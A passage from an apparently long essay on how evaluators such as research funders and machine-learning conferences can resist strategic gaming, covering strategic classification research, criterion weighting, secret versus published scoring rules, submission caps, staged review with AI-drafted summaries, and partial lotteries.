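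Giving more people access to a score can also make it less informative. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) shows that when the stakes rise, people's behaviour reveals more about their ability to game the measure and less about how they would act if they weren't trying to influence it. New observers can raise the stakes, so showing them the same behaviour can leave existing observers worse informed. If universities start using a funder's review scores in promotion decisions, for example, the scores may become less useful to the funder even though its own rule for using them is unchanged.

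### Raising the bar instead

Many evaluators have to say yes or no, and their most obvious response to gaming is to demand a higher score. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models such decisions as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people based on their features. The Contestant sees the rule and may change their features at a cost. The Jury wants its decisions to be correct for people's original features. Acceptance is worth +1 to the Contestant and rejection −1, so a Contestant who would otherwise be rejected will change their features only if this costs less than 2.

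Their example is a school that notices children from homes with many books do better, and starts using the number of books in admissions. But parents can buy books that nobody reads. Suppose the school wants children from homes with more than 60 books, and that when each extra book costs 0.05, families will buy up to 39 to get in. If the school sets its bar at 60, families with as few as 21 books can reach it. If it sets the bar at 100, exactly the families that started with more than 60 can reach it.

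The school was able to restore perfect accuracy because books cost every family the same. Hardt and colleagues prove that an evaluator can efficiently learn a nearly optimal rule for a broader class of *separable* costs, where the cost of a change is a value for the new features minus a value for the old ones, or zero if the result is negative. For general costs, even finding a rule close to the best one is NP-hard, which roughly means that no efficient method is known and most computer scientists expect none to exist. In experiments with review spam on a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the assumed costs were somewhat wrong.

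The bar of 100 makes the school more accurate at the families' expense. A family with 70 books always deserved a place but now has to buy 30 more. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2019) defines the *social burden* as the average cost that qualified people would have to pay for acceptance. If qualified families are spread evenly between 60 and 140 books, the burden is zero with the bar at 60, 0.125 with the bar at 80, and 0.5 with the bar at 100.

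Milli and colleagues prove that this trade-off holds quite generally. Any rule that is more accurate than the one that ignores gaming also raises the social burden, and the most accurate rule has the highest burden of any rule worth considering. They suggest setting the bar between these two rules, particularly where the people who qualify, such as disaster victims applying for aid, are badly placed to bear that burden.

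The proof assumes that people only game the score and do not improve, and that looking more qualified always takes more effort. The trade-off is also less regular when an institution chooses among different models rather than adjusting one threshold. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) reports experiments in which models of similar accuracy imposed very different burdens, and the burden tended to be highest at middling accuracy. An institution may therefore be able to find an accurate model that places a relatively small burden on the people being judged.

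Frankel and Kartik's remedy has the opposite effect on the people being judged. In their model, the cost of gaming rises with the square of the weight, so lowering the weight from 0.68 to 0.59 cuts that cost by about a quarter. This is because their remedy makes each extra point worth less, whereas the school keeps the full reward for passing and moves the passing mark. A funder that can vary the size of its awards might improve accuracy while saving applicants some effort, but one that has to give all or nothing has fewer options.

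### Who pays the most

The burden often falls unevenly. Suppose books cost one group of families 0.10 each, twice what everyone else pays. With the bar at 80, that group's burden is 0.25 and everyone else's is 0.125. Raising the bar to 100 increases the burdens to 1.0 and 0.5, so the gap is four times as large. Families in that group with between 60 and 80 books would have to spend at least 2 to reach 100, so they don't try, and the school rejects them although they qualify.

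Milli and colleagues prove that raising the threshold for acceptance widens this kind of gap whenever one group finds it proportionally harder to raise its scores and the groups otherwise look the same. Under slightly stronger assumptions about how hard it is to raise a score, the same happens when qualified members of one group start with lower scores. They give the example of grammatical errors in job applications. Errors may suggest that a native speaker was careless, but a careful non-native speaker may still make them, so a rule that relies on errors will underrate qualified non-native speakers. A funder that reacts to polished AI prose by demanding even better prose could easily underrate qualified scientists who write in a second language.

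Milli and colleagues also looked at 301,536 American credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. When the researchers assumed a fixed cost for each extra point, raising the score required for a loan increased the burden on black borrowers more than on white borrowers. The difference in scores comes from the data, but the size of the extra burden depends on the assumed cost, which the data do not measure.

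A common fairness check is whether an institution accepts qualified people from two groups at the same rate. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) points out that equal rates do not guarantee similar burdens. For example, two groups might get into a school equally often while one spends twice as much on books.

*Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) shows that deterministic thresholds also inherently violate the principle that similar people should be treated similarly, and that gaming widens the differences near the threshold. Incentives change again when applicants compete for a fixed number of places, because the outcome depends on their rank. *Strategic Ranking* (Liu, Garg and Borgs, 2021) finds that some randomness in who gets the reward can reduce the disadvantage of applicants with fewer resources.

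### Guarding against what people have reason to send

An evaluator can guard against every possible submission, or only against those that somebody would benefit from sending. The second approach often results in a much smaller loss. In the unit-variance example, a funder that assumed applicants might change their scores by any amount in any direction would have to ignore the scores, and its loss would be 1.00. The loss is only 0.289 under Frankel and Kartik's rule, because it is designed for applicants who want larger awards and stop gaming when it is no longer worthwhile.

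Research on image recognition gives a sense of the savings. In *adversarial training*, developers train a classifier on images altered slightly to cause as many mistakes as possible, which prepares it for an opponent who benefits from any mistake. In *Adversaries with Incentives*, Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024) trained classifiers against opponents with narrower aims. In one set of tests, on small pictures of animals and vehicles, the opponent gained only if the classifier mistook an animal for a vehicle or the reverse. The table gives the percentage of pictures that one type of network classified correctly.

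| Training | Unaltered pictures | Attacks across the two categories | Attacks aiming for any mistake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No protection | 93.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Against attacks across categories | 85.1 | 73.4 | 33.4 |
| Against any attack | 79.8 | 67.4 | 45.5 |

Preparing the classifier for any attack lowered its accuracy on unaltered pictures by 13.3 percentage points. Preparing it for an opponent with narrower aims lowered accuracy by 8 points and gave better protection against that opponent, because the classifier didn't have to defend distinctions that nobody wanted to attack. But the classifier prepared this way did much worse when the opponent had broader aims.

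The benefit of narrower training also depends on what the opponent wants. When Ehrenberg and colleagues repeated the test with an opponent who gained only from mistakes within a category, such as mistaking a dog for a cat, the narrower training raised accuracy against that opponent by only about 3 points, from 49.6 to 52.5. It also did slightly worse on unaltered pictures than full adversarial training did. Mistakes within a category are the easiest to cause, so full adversarial training already concentrated on them.

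*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues, 2021) puts both approaches into one framework by giving each person a number for how much they want to be accepted. If the number is 1 for everyone, the result is the school admissions game. If the numbers make everyone want the wrong decision, qualified people try to get rejected and unqualified people try to get accepted, which is the assumption behind adversarial training. That assumption applies to few funders, because excellent scientists rarely try to get rejected.

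In other settings, it can be less obvious what result people want. Sundaram and colleagues describe how, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, some people with paid leave wanted to qualify for a test, while some people on low incomes wanted to avoid one because a positive result could cost them their wages. An evaluator who assumed that everyone wanted a test would have misread the second group's answers. In some settings, an evaluator who allows for such mixed motives may also need far more data to learn a good rule than one who guards against the worst case, although this problem does not arise for the separable costs that Hardt and colleagues studied.

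An evaluator that is unsure about people's motives can hedge. Ehrenberg and colleagues trained some classifiers mostly against the opponent they expected and occasionally against others chosen at random. As they added more of these others, the classifiers lost some of their advantage when the guess about the opponent was right, but did less badly when it was wrong. In the worst cases, they were still less safe than classifiers trained against any attack.

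## Choosing criteria and deciding what to tell submitters

Most reviews add up marks on several criteria, so a funder can discourage gaming by moving weight from criteria that are easy to game to ones that are hard to game, rather than lowering the weight on all of them. How much weight to move depends on how well each criterion predicts quality when applicants are honest, and on how easily they can game it. The funder also has to decide how much to tell applicants about the weights, because they respond to a weight only if they know it or can guess it.

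### Weighing prediction against gaming

The single-score model extends easily to several criteria. Suppose an applicant's mark on criterion *k* is

x_k = q + e_k + m_kβ_kγ

Here *q* is the project's quality, e_k is an honest marking error with variance s_k², β_k is the weight on the criterion, m_k is how easy the criterion is to game, and γ is the applicant's gaming ability. The award is the weighted sum of the marks plus a constant. If quality and gaming ability each have a variance of 1 and all these quantities are independent, the most accurate weights are proportional to

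1 / (s_k² + 2Gm_k)

where *G* is the sum of m_kβ_k² over all the criteria. It measures how much a person's award rises with each extra unit of gaming ability.

If nobody games the criteria, the formula reduces to the usual advice to give noisy measures less weight. Gaming acts like extra noise, and more of it affects criteria that are easier to game. A funder that keeps refitting its weights to the latest data ends up with Gm_k in the formula instead of 2Gm_k, so it makes only half the correction for gaming. Either way, a criterion that is accurate but easy to game usually deserves some weight.

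Ian Ball reaches a similar conclusion in *Scoring Strategic Agents* (2019). In his model, an intermediary such as a credit bureau combines several features of a person into a score, which someone else uses to make a decision. The person can distort each feature, and only they know how hard that is for them. The most accurate score underweights some features to deter distortion and overweights others so that it is still right on average. Ball also finds that the decision maker does better seeing only the score than seeing every feature. A decision maker who saw the features would be tempted to put weight back on the most informative ones, and people would expect this and distort those features more. A funder could apply this by having staff add up the marks and show the board only the totals, although the board would then be less likely to notice mistakes.

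A criterion can be worth choosing for the effort it encourages as well as for its accuracy. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2020), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan ask when an evaluator can get people to put their effort into improvement. In their example, a teacher grades pupils on a test and on homework. Suppose an hour of study adds 6 marks to each, an hour spent preparing to cheat adds 10 to the test alone, and an hour of copying adds 10 to the homework alone. Pupils do best by cheating if only the test counts, and by copying if only homework counts. But if the two count equally, an hour of study is worth 6 marks and an hour of cheating or copying only 5, so pupils study.

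Two criteria that are each easy to game can therefore reward honest work when the teacher uses them together. This fails if an hour of study adds only 4 marks on each criterion, because pupils can gain 5 on each by splitting the hour between cheating and copying. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, in general, an evaluator can encourage an activity unless some mixture of other activities would do at least as well on every criterion for less effort. They also show that if any reasonable rule can encourage an activity, a simple weighted sum can.

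A pilot experiment prepares a grant applicant much as studying prepares a student, because it helps them write a better work plan, budget and account of the risks. Scoring all three used to make gaming harder, since applicants had to work on each one separately. This is less of an obstacle now that one language model can write every section, so adding more written criteria probably won't help much.

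### Paying people to change their behaviour

A funder can use old records to estimate how well a criterion predicts quality, but not how easy it is to game. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) measured this in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* by paying people to change what they did. Their experiment, with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, imitated digital lenders, which decide whom to lend to partly based on how applicants use their phones. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so their app made weekly payments instead.

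The app recorded over 1,000 features of phone use. In some weeks it paid participants a flat amount, which showed how they behaved without incentives. In other weeks it made them a random offer for one behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. The researchers compared these weeks to estimate how hard each behaviour was to change. Their model, like the one above, assumes that people respond in proportion to the payment. That assumption roughly fitted the data, although people seemed to respond less to penalties than to rewards.

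The table shows estimates of how much a typical participant would change a few of these behaviours if the app paid one cent for each extra unit.

| Behaviour | Weekly change for one cent per unit |
| --- | --- |
| Texts sent | 29 |
| Texts received | 27 |
| Calls made | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 0.9 |
| Number of people who text you | 0.2 |
| Average length of evening calls, in seconds | under 0.001 |

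Received texts were almost as easy to change as sent ones, even though they look hard to fake. This may be because people can ask their friends to text them. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th. Participants who said they had advanced technical skills found it only 9 per cent easier than the rest, so a lender couldn't identify the people best at gaming the system by asking about such skills.

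The researchers then built two rules for each of several targets, such as having a high income. The standard rule used LASSO, a common method that selects a few good predictors and assumes that behaviour will stay the same. The *strategy-robust* rule also accounted for the estimated costs of changing each behaviour. For income, it put 13 per cent less weight on calls made and 73 per cent less on texts sent than the standard rule did. It also replaced texts received with evening texts, which were harder to change.

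### What disclosure cost in Kenya

In the last stage, the app offered to pay people if it guessed that they belonged to a target group. It told some participants only the target group, and showed others the exact formula and a calculator for working out their earnings. The table gives the typical error in the payments (the root mean squared error), compared with what the researchers would have paid based on each person's actual characteristics.

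| Rule | Formula secret | Formula disclosed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Strategy-robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rules increased their error by 23 per cent. Disclosing strategy-robust rules instead produced an error 9.3 per cent higher than that of the secret standard rules, with a standard error of 4.2 percentage points. The strategy-robust rules did 11 per cent worse when disclosed than when kept secret. The 9.3 per cent figure has changed between drafts. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) reported about 8 per cent, while *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023) reported 6 per cent, along with 17 per cent for the standard rules.

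The experiment is good evidence that people respond to a published formula and that allowing for this reduces error. When the formulas were public, the strategy-robust rules had 11 per cent less error than the standard ones, which is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021). But the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. Phone use explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in income, and even the best rules had errors about as large as the average payment. The researchers also chose targets for which the two kinds of rule differed, and these may be more sensitive to gaming than most, according to the 2026 online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*.

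The behavioural model also overestimated how much damage gaming would do. It predicted an error of $7.78 for the standard rules after disclosure, but the actual error was $4.64. Much of the strategy-robust correction came from allowing for differences in gaming ability. The researchers initially chose the size of this allowance so that the two kinds of rule would differ noticeably in simulations, and kept it after checking it against behaviour in the first few weeks. A funder would face the same difficulty, because measuring how much applicants differ in gaming ability is much harder than seeing that some criteria are easier to game than others.

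Most funders can't run an experiment like this, but they can ask people to guess. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, mostly American online workers, how Kenyans would respond to various payments. The guesses correlated at only 0.30 with the measured costs and greatly understated how much the behaviours differed. In simulations, rules based on the guesses still achieved about 80 per cent of the possible gain for income, but none for intelligence. A funder's own estimates of how long it takes to raise each mark might be similarly useful.

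### Keeping the rule secret

Many organisations keep their rule secret and refit it when its predictions get worse. Björkegren and colleagues simulated repeated refitting using their estimates of Kenyan behaviour. After about four rounds, the refitted rules were nearly as accurate as the strategy-robust ones, but then they became less accurate. The refitted rules for predicting intelligence eventually did worse than a rule that had never been refitted. A research funder might also have to wait years for the results it needs to refit its rule.

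Secrecy can fail suddenly too. Bloomberg reported that one fraudster used 30 SIM cards to study a digital lender's decisions for several months, then took $30,000 in a day and disappeared. Secrecy was more likely to hold in the Kenya experiment than in a setting like that, because each target ran for a short time and participants who had seen the formula for a target never received the secret version of that challenge afterwards. The results for the secret rules are therefore close to a best case, and the long-run loss from disclosure may be lower than 23 per cent.

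A funder that prefers secrecy can still use weights that account for gaming, which protect against a leak with little loss of accuracy. In Kenya, these weights increased the error by about 2 per cent in data from weeks without incentives. When the rules were in use but secret, the rules with these weights had about 2 per cent less error than the standard ones, although this difference could easily be chance.

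### Random draws and private benchmarks

A funder could also publish a pool of criteria and draw a few at random after applicants have submitted their proposals. This saves work for reviewers, but it may not reduce gaming. Suppose the funder draws one of three criteria and gives it a weight of 0.6. An applicant who cares only about the average award will game each criterion as much as if all three had a weight of 0.2. The awards will also be less accurate, because they depend on which criterion is drawn.

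Drawing criteria at random makes more sense if the funder lacks the resources to assess every criterion properly. It can also reduce gaming if applicants dislike risk, or if preparing for a criterion takes a fixed amount of work that isn't worth doing for a one-in-three chance that the criterion will be drawn.

Hiding the pool itself has a different effect. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this effect for AI benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. Truong and colleagues assume that developers really improve their models on whatever tasks they train for. But benchmarks cover only some of the tasks that matter to society, so developers may neglect the rest. The paper proves that a fixed, published set of tasks with such gaps can't guarantee the best outcome for society.

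In their simplest alternative, the evaluator draws one task from a hidden set. The developer does best by training for every task it thinks might come up, in proportion to how likely each seems. For example, suppose the evaluator tests only mathematics and coding, but the developer knows its model gives poor medical advice. If the developer suspects the evaluator might test this too, it has a reason to fix the problem, even though the evaluator has never thought of it. The worst-case loss to society is proportional to the gap between what the developer expects and what actually matters. A developer that knew the hidden set would train for that set alone, so the benefit depends on keeping it hidden.

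Each round of testing shows developers more of what the evaluator tends to test. Testing more tasks per round makes scores less noisy but also reveals more. In the model, after *t* rounds of *k* tasks each, the upper limit on the loss has reached kt/(kt + N) of its maximum, where *N* is the number of tasks that exist. With 400 tasks and 10 tested each week, this fraction is a fifth after ten weeks and more than half after a year. Drawing new tasks from the same distribution doesn't solve this, because developers have learned which kinds of task to expect. The evaluator has to keep finding gaps in its coverage, for example from users' reports of failures, and add tasks to fill them.

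Truong and colleagues tested these ideas in simulations based on 48 AI systems' answers to 13,542 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad exam for language models. They reduced the questions to eight underlying skills and let the evaluator test only four of them at first. Without corrections, simulated developers specialised more and more in what the evaluator tested, and they did so faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks per round. With corrections, the problem grew at first and then shrank. Results were worst when the evaluator revealed many tasks and rarely updated them, which Truong and colleagues say is the default for many benchmarks. The developers were simulated, though, and it isn't clear how quickly real evaluators can fill gaps. HELM, a well-known collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years.

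### What secrecy costs applicants

Honest applicants have to guess what a secret rule rewards, and they may guess wrong. When Björkegren and colleagues told people only the target, 61 per cent of the estimated changes in behaviour were opposite to what the rule rewarded, compared with 26 per cent among people who saw the formula. Many of these changes were too small to distinguish from chance. An applicant who doesn't know that pilot results count might spend months recruiting partner institutions instead. A funder that keeps its criteria secret therefore also loses the benefit of any criterion it chose to encourage improvement.

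Former panel members, frequent applicants and university grants offices will gradually work out much of a secret rule anyway, which gives them an advantage over newcomers. A rejected applicant who doesn't know the rule also can't show that the panel misapplied it. This matters most for decisions such as welfare eligibility. EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions about them. Private benchmarks can also make evaluations harder to audit, as Truong and colleagues acknowledge. One compromise is to publish the criteria and weights but keep the test questions private until the round is over, then release them and write new ones.

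### A choice among three criteria

Suppose the funder marks each proposal on its work plan, its pilot results and its letters from partner institutions. In old records, work plans were the most accurate guide to quality, with an error variance of 0.5, compared with 1 for pilot results and 4 for letters. But work plans and letters are easy to game, so the funder sets *m* at 2 for work plans, 0.1 for pilot results and 3 for letters. The formula above gives these weights and losses, where loss is again the average squared difference between award and quality.

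| Approach | Work plan | Pilot results | Letters | Loss if nobody games | Loss once published |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights from old records | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.235 | 0.446 |
| Weights allowing for gaming | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.272 | 0.303 |
| Same, without the work plan | 0 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.445 | 0.447 |

The funder does better to cut the work plan's weight by about 40 per cent and give more weight to pilot results than to drop the plan because people can game it. Dropping it is as bad as giving it full weight. Björkegren and colleagues similarly found in simulations that excluding the most easily changed behaviours sometimes made predictions worse. Dropping the letters instead raises the loss only from 0.303 to 0.327, which may be worth it to save everyone the trouble of collecting them.

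If the funder keeps the old weights secret and nobody works them out, its loss is only 0.235. But suppose half the applicants work them out and gaming ability averages 2. The loss then rises to 0.551, which is worse than if the funder had published the same weights. As in the single-score model, the constant can cancel out gaming by all applicants but not gaming by only half of them. With the adjusted weights, the loss is 0.319 if half the applicants know them and 0.303 if everyone does.

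So unless the funder is confident that it can keep a secret, it should probably publish the adjusted weights. The main risk is that it has underestimated how easily applicants can game the pilot results. A value of 0.1 is reasonable only if applicants can't get away with inventing results, which depends on how well the funder checks them.

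## Limiting attempts, staging the review and using lotteries

Better criteria do not reduce the number of applications, and each application is another chance for reviewers to make a mistake in someone's favour. Funders can limit how often people apply, read most applications only briefly, or leave part of the decision to chance. Several large funders and conferences have recently changed their rules, mostly because they were running short of reviewers' time.

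### Limits now in force

Since its 25 September 2025 application deadline, NIH has accepted at most six applications a year from each principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project. Resubmissions count towards the six. NIH (2025) explained that AI tools had let investigators submit more than 40 distinct applications in a single round, which could unfairly strain its reviewers. The agency expected the cap to affect few people, since few investigators average more than six applications a year.

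Under the same notice, NIH does not consider an application the applicant's original idea if AI substantially developed any section of it. If NIH detects this after an award, it can suspend or end the grant and refer the case to the Office of Research Integrity. At the University of California, San Francisco, investigators must now certify that AI did not substantially develop any part of their application, according to UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*. The cap is much easier to enforce than the AI rule because NIH only has to count each applicant's submissions.

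The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the largest machine-learning conferences, introduced two limits for its 2027 meeting. No author may appear on more than 20 papers, and each may appear on only one paper that has no qualified reviewer among its authors. To qualify, a reviewer must have published at a major venue in the field. In September 2026 the organisers explained that newcomers were outnumbering experts, and that AI can now produce "paper-shaped objects" for people who cannot check the claims in them. About 20 per cent of submissions to the previous conference had no qualified reviewer among their authors. The organisers rejected a quarter of these without a full review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of other papers, though they considered many of them excellent.

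If an author exceeds either limit, ICLR's organisers reject the excess papers at random. This gives authors a good reason to choose their best papers themselves. AISTATS, another machine-learning conference, has set its 2027 limits at 12 papers per author, or three for authors who have never had a paper accepted at any of four conferences.

The European Research Council (ERC), the EU's main funder of investigator-led research, planned tougher limits on reapplying and then mostly withdrew them. It already barred people from applying for a year or two if their last proposal had scored poorly at the first step of the review. On 16 April 2026 its president, Maria Leptin, announced that each ban would last a year longer. In *ERC President explains stricter application measures amid rising demand for funding*, Leptin (2026) wrote that the system had worked well when panels handled between 50 and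 150 proposals, but that some now had more than 250, and that asking people to wait until their ideas were ready had had little effect.

Many researchers objected, and on 29 April the European Research Council restored the old rules for most of its 2027 grants (ERC, 2026). Applicants who received a C at the first step in 2025 or 2026, or a B in 2026, still cannot apply. The council kept wider restrictions for Synergy Grants, which fund small groups. Researchers who scored poorly in one of the main schemes for individuals now also cannot enter the 2027 Synergy competition.

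The next call for Starting Grants, for early-career researchers, closed in October 2026 with 7,710 applications and enough money to fund about one in 20 (The Brussels Times, *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit*, 2026). That was up from 4,807 applications the year before (ERC, *Starting Grants 2026 applications*, 2025). It is hard to say how much the reversal contributed to the increase, because the council had also widened the range of eligible career stages, and applications had already grown by 22 per cent the year before under much the same bans.

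The British funder UKRI is combining eight measures from October 2026, aiming to halve grant processing time by 2031. It cites high application volumes, low success rates and generative AI as reasons. It will work with research organisations to limit the number of applications to selected competitions, and will test having its own staff reject some applications before expert review. More competitions will use distributed peer review, in which applicants assess one another's proposals. UKRI will also interview applicants for some higher-risk awards and compare AI assessments of past applications with its actual decisions.

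### What caps and bans can stop

In the earlier worked example, a single draft of an average idea had about a 5 per cent chance of passing. If an applicant submits 40 versions and reviewers judge each one independently, the chance that at least one passes is 85 per cent. A cap of six submissions lowers this to 25 per cent. The cap does not limit private drafts, so it mainly affects people who use the real panel to find out what works.

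People can also get round a cap on individuals by putting a colleague's name on the application. ICLR's organisers acknowledge that their rule for new authors gives qualified reviewers a reason to offer "gift authorships" on papers they did not work on. The limit of 20 papers is partly meant to restrict how often one person can do this.

A temporary ban after rejection can change which ideas people submit, as well as how many. Suppose a researcher has a strong idea, with a 40 per cent chance of winning a grant, in half of all years, and a weak idea, with a 5 per cent chance, in the rest. Writing an application takes effort worth 2 per cent of a grant. Without a ban, the researcher applies every year, because even the weak idea has an expected gain of 3 per cent of a grant after subtracting the effort. Now suppose that rejected applicants must sit out the following year. A year of eligibility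 is worth about 15 per cent of a grant to this researcher, so risking it on a weak idea is not worthwhile.

If everyone is in this position and the chances stay the same, applications fall by about 60 per cent and all the remaining ones are strong. But the number of strong applications also falls, by about 23 per cent, because researchers with strong ideas often lose too and some will have another strong idea in the year they sit out. The ERC bans only people who score poorly at the first step, not everyone who fails to win.

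All this depends on researchers knowing which of their ideas are weak. If they can't tell, a ban reduces the number of applications without improving them. It may also encourage gaming, because people who are allowed fewer applications have more reason to polish each one.

### Simulated caps at a machine-learning conference

In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, had two independent committees review a sample of its submissions. In each experiment, only about half of one committee's accepted papers also got past the other. Each committee accepted roughly a quarter of the sample, so they disagreed about roughly a quarter of the papers in it.

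In *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (November 2026), Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei used these experiments to build a simulation of conference review. Each simulated reviewer sees a paper's quality plus a random error whose variance is 2.45 times that of quality. The average scores of two sets of three reviewers then have a correlation of 1/(1 + 2.45/3), or 0.55, which matches the 2014 experiment. The simulated committees agree on 50.5 per cent of accepted papers, close to the 50 and 49 per cent in the two experiments, although the researchers did not fit the model to those figures.

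The amount of disagreement in the simulation therefore seems roughly right. But "quality" in the simulation means whatever reviewers' judgements have in common, so if reviewers all favour fluent prose, fluent prose counts as quality.

Under the present system, three reviewers spend about two hours each on every paper. In the simulation, this system accepts 63 per cent of the papers in the true top quarter. The table shows what happens with different limits on who may submit. It includes a cap of two papers per lead author, because a cap of 20 would have affected fewer than 0.2 per cent of ICLR authors.

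| Limit | Papers submitted | Review hours per paper written | Top 3% of papers accepted | Blocked papers led by the newest authors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 6.0 | 91% | – |
| ICLR's rule for new authors | 96% | 5.8 | 89% | 76% |
| At least one author must have a past acceptance | 90% | 5.4 | 84% | 68% |
| Two papers per lead author | 76% | 4.5 | 89% | 29% |

None of these limits improves the selection of the best papers, and only the cap of two saves much work. The rules based on past acceptances do poorly because those acceptances came from the same noisy reviews. In the model, authors with a past acceptance are only about a tenth of a standard deviation more able than those without one.

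The difference appears larger in ICLR's records. Even after the organisers had removed a quarter of the papers without a qualified reviewer among their authors, the rest of that group did much worse than other submissions. One likely reason is that the simulation has no low-effort submissions, which were a large part of ICLR's concern. I therefore trust the finding that the rule saves little work more than the finding that it doesn't improve selection. The small saving fits ICLR's figures, since only about 40 per cent of the papers without a reviewer, or 8 per cent of all submissions, had authors with more than one such paper.

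### A short read for everyone and a long read for a few

The ERC already reviews in two steps. Applicants submit everything at once, but panels first read only a five-page synopsis and the applicant's CV and track record to decide which proposals to examine more closely. ERC (2025) considers it unmanageable to request the full proposal later, because this would lengthen the cycle and give reviewers more work at the first stage. The current process saves time for reviewers but not for applicants, who still write the full proposal.

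Asking for a short proposal first may not save applicants much time either. *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2019) describes how two NSF divisions switched to two-stage applications in 2012, partly to reduce applicants' workload. The total workload barely changed, and the divisions later abandoned the scheme.

Arbuzov and colleagues propose a more radical design for conferences. First, an AI system reads every full paper and sends back those that are badly written or contain basic errors of reasoning, without judging the idea. The AI then drafts a *gist* of each remaining paper, with separate parts for the problem, the idea, the claimed result and the evidence. The authors correct and approve it. One author from each submission must serve as a reader and rank sets of ten randomly chosen gists from best to worst. Twenty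 different readers rank each paper this way.

The papers with the best average placings each get three full reviews, in which reviewers check whether the evidence supports the claims in the gist. Papers with a confirmed flaw are removed. The final ranking combines the full reviews with the placings and gives most of the weight to the placings. The table shows the work for every 1,000 submissions.

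| Stage | Papers in | Papers out | Expert hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI check | 1,000 | 800 | 0 |
| Sorting the gists | 800 | 300 | 1,600 |
| Full reviews | 300 | 245 accepted | 1,800 |

This takes 3.4 hours per submission instead of 6, not counting about half an hour for authors to approve each gist. In the simulation, the share of the true top quarter that gets accepted rises from 63 to 81 per cent, and the share of the top 2.5 per cent that gets a spotlight or an oral presentation rises from 20 to 66 per cent. A conference could get a good part of this second gain without any new stages by choosing spotlights and oral presentations on average scores instead of leaving the choice to its chairs. Authors rejected at either of the first two stages would no longer get a written review.

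Nobody has measured how well people judge papers from gists, whether authors chosen without regard to experience read as well as current reviewers, or how reliable the AI check would be. The simulation assumes that each of these judgements is as noisy as one full review today. Under the new design, papers ranked between the top 3 and 10 per cent get in 95.5 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent now. They would still get in 85.8 per cent of the time if sorting gists were three times as noisy as assumed. A quicker version, which takes two hours per submission, matches the present system but does worse if the readers are twice as noisy as assumed.

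The sorting stage has some precedent. Applicants for time on the ALMA telescope rank one another's short proposals in sets of ten. Arbuzov and colleagues report that the results over more than 8,000 proposals showed the same broad trends as panel reviews.

### How authors could game a short summary

A gist is easier to optimise than a paper because it is much shorter. An author could ask a language model to rank their gist against nine from last year, then rewrite it and repeat until it ranks first. Since the conference's AI drafts the gist from the paper, the author could also adjust the paper until the draft sounds impressive. It is also tempting to claim more than the paper shows, because reviewers check the evidence only if the paper becomes a finalist, and an author whose paper would not otherwise get that far has little to lose.

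Twenty readers protect against one careless or biased reader, but not against a gist that appeals to all of them. Averaging over more readers can even make this appeal more valuable, because less random error hides its effect. The table gives the approximate chance of acceptance, at the simulation's noise levels, for a paper of exactly middling quality if its author alone finds a way to make every reader overrate it by the same amount. That amount is measured in standard deviations of quality. In the staged design, only the people who sort the gists overrate the paper.

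| Amount by which readers overrate the paper | Three full reviews | Staged design |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 15% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 32% | 18% |
| 1 | 53% | 67% |

So the staged design is safer if authors can exaggerate only modestly, but riskier if they become very good at it. The final check should catch false claims, which would lower the last figure, but reviewers couldn't confirm a flaw in a paper that only describes true results attractively. Even if they remove an oversold finalist, the honest paper that narrowly missed the cut because of it has already been rejected.

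Arbuzov and colleagues leave gaming out of their model and say that the defences against it are untested, but they did simulate papers whose presentation sways every reader in the same way. With three full reviews, this made committees agree with each other more often but choose worse papers, so agreement between reviewers is poor evidence that a review process resists gaming. The staged design was almost unaffected, but only because the simulation assumed that the fixed format of a gist removes the effect of presentation. A conference could test that assumption by giving full reviews to a random 5 per cent of the papers rejected at the gist stage, which would take about 150 hours for every 1,000 submissions.

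### Lotteries and wasted effort

In a *partial lottery*, reviewers decide which proposals are good enough to fund, and the funder draws the winners from these at random. The best-known argument for partial lotteries is that they save applicants time. In Gross and Bergstrom's model, each scientist has a project of value *v* and decides how strong a proposal to write. Writing takes time away from research, although it also clarifies the scientist's ideas, which makes up for a third of that loss. Scientists with better projects find strong proposals easier to write and gain more from being funded.

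If reviewers can rank proposals perfectly, every winner writes a proposal of the same strength, just strong enough that the scientist at the cut-off, whose project is worth *v\**, would gain nothing by writing one. In the paper's numerical example, a scientist with a better project, worth *v*, gives up research worth *v\**²/*v*. As grants become scarcer, *v\** rises, so every winner has to do more work for a grant of the same value.

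A lottery multiplies an applicant's expected gain by the chance of being drawn, and applicants scale down their effort by the same factor. The total effort applicants spend per grant therefore depends on how many people qualify for the draw, not on how many win. The table applies this to a funder with 1,000 applicants and 200 grants. Project values run from 0.25 to 1, and low values are more common. The last column assumes that winning a grant also brings the scientist prestige worth 0.25, which has no value to science.

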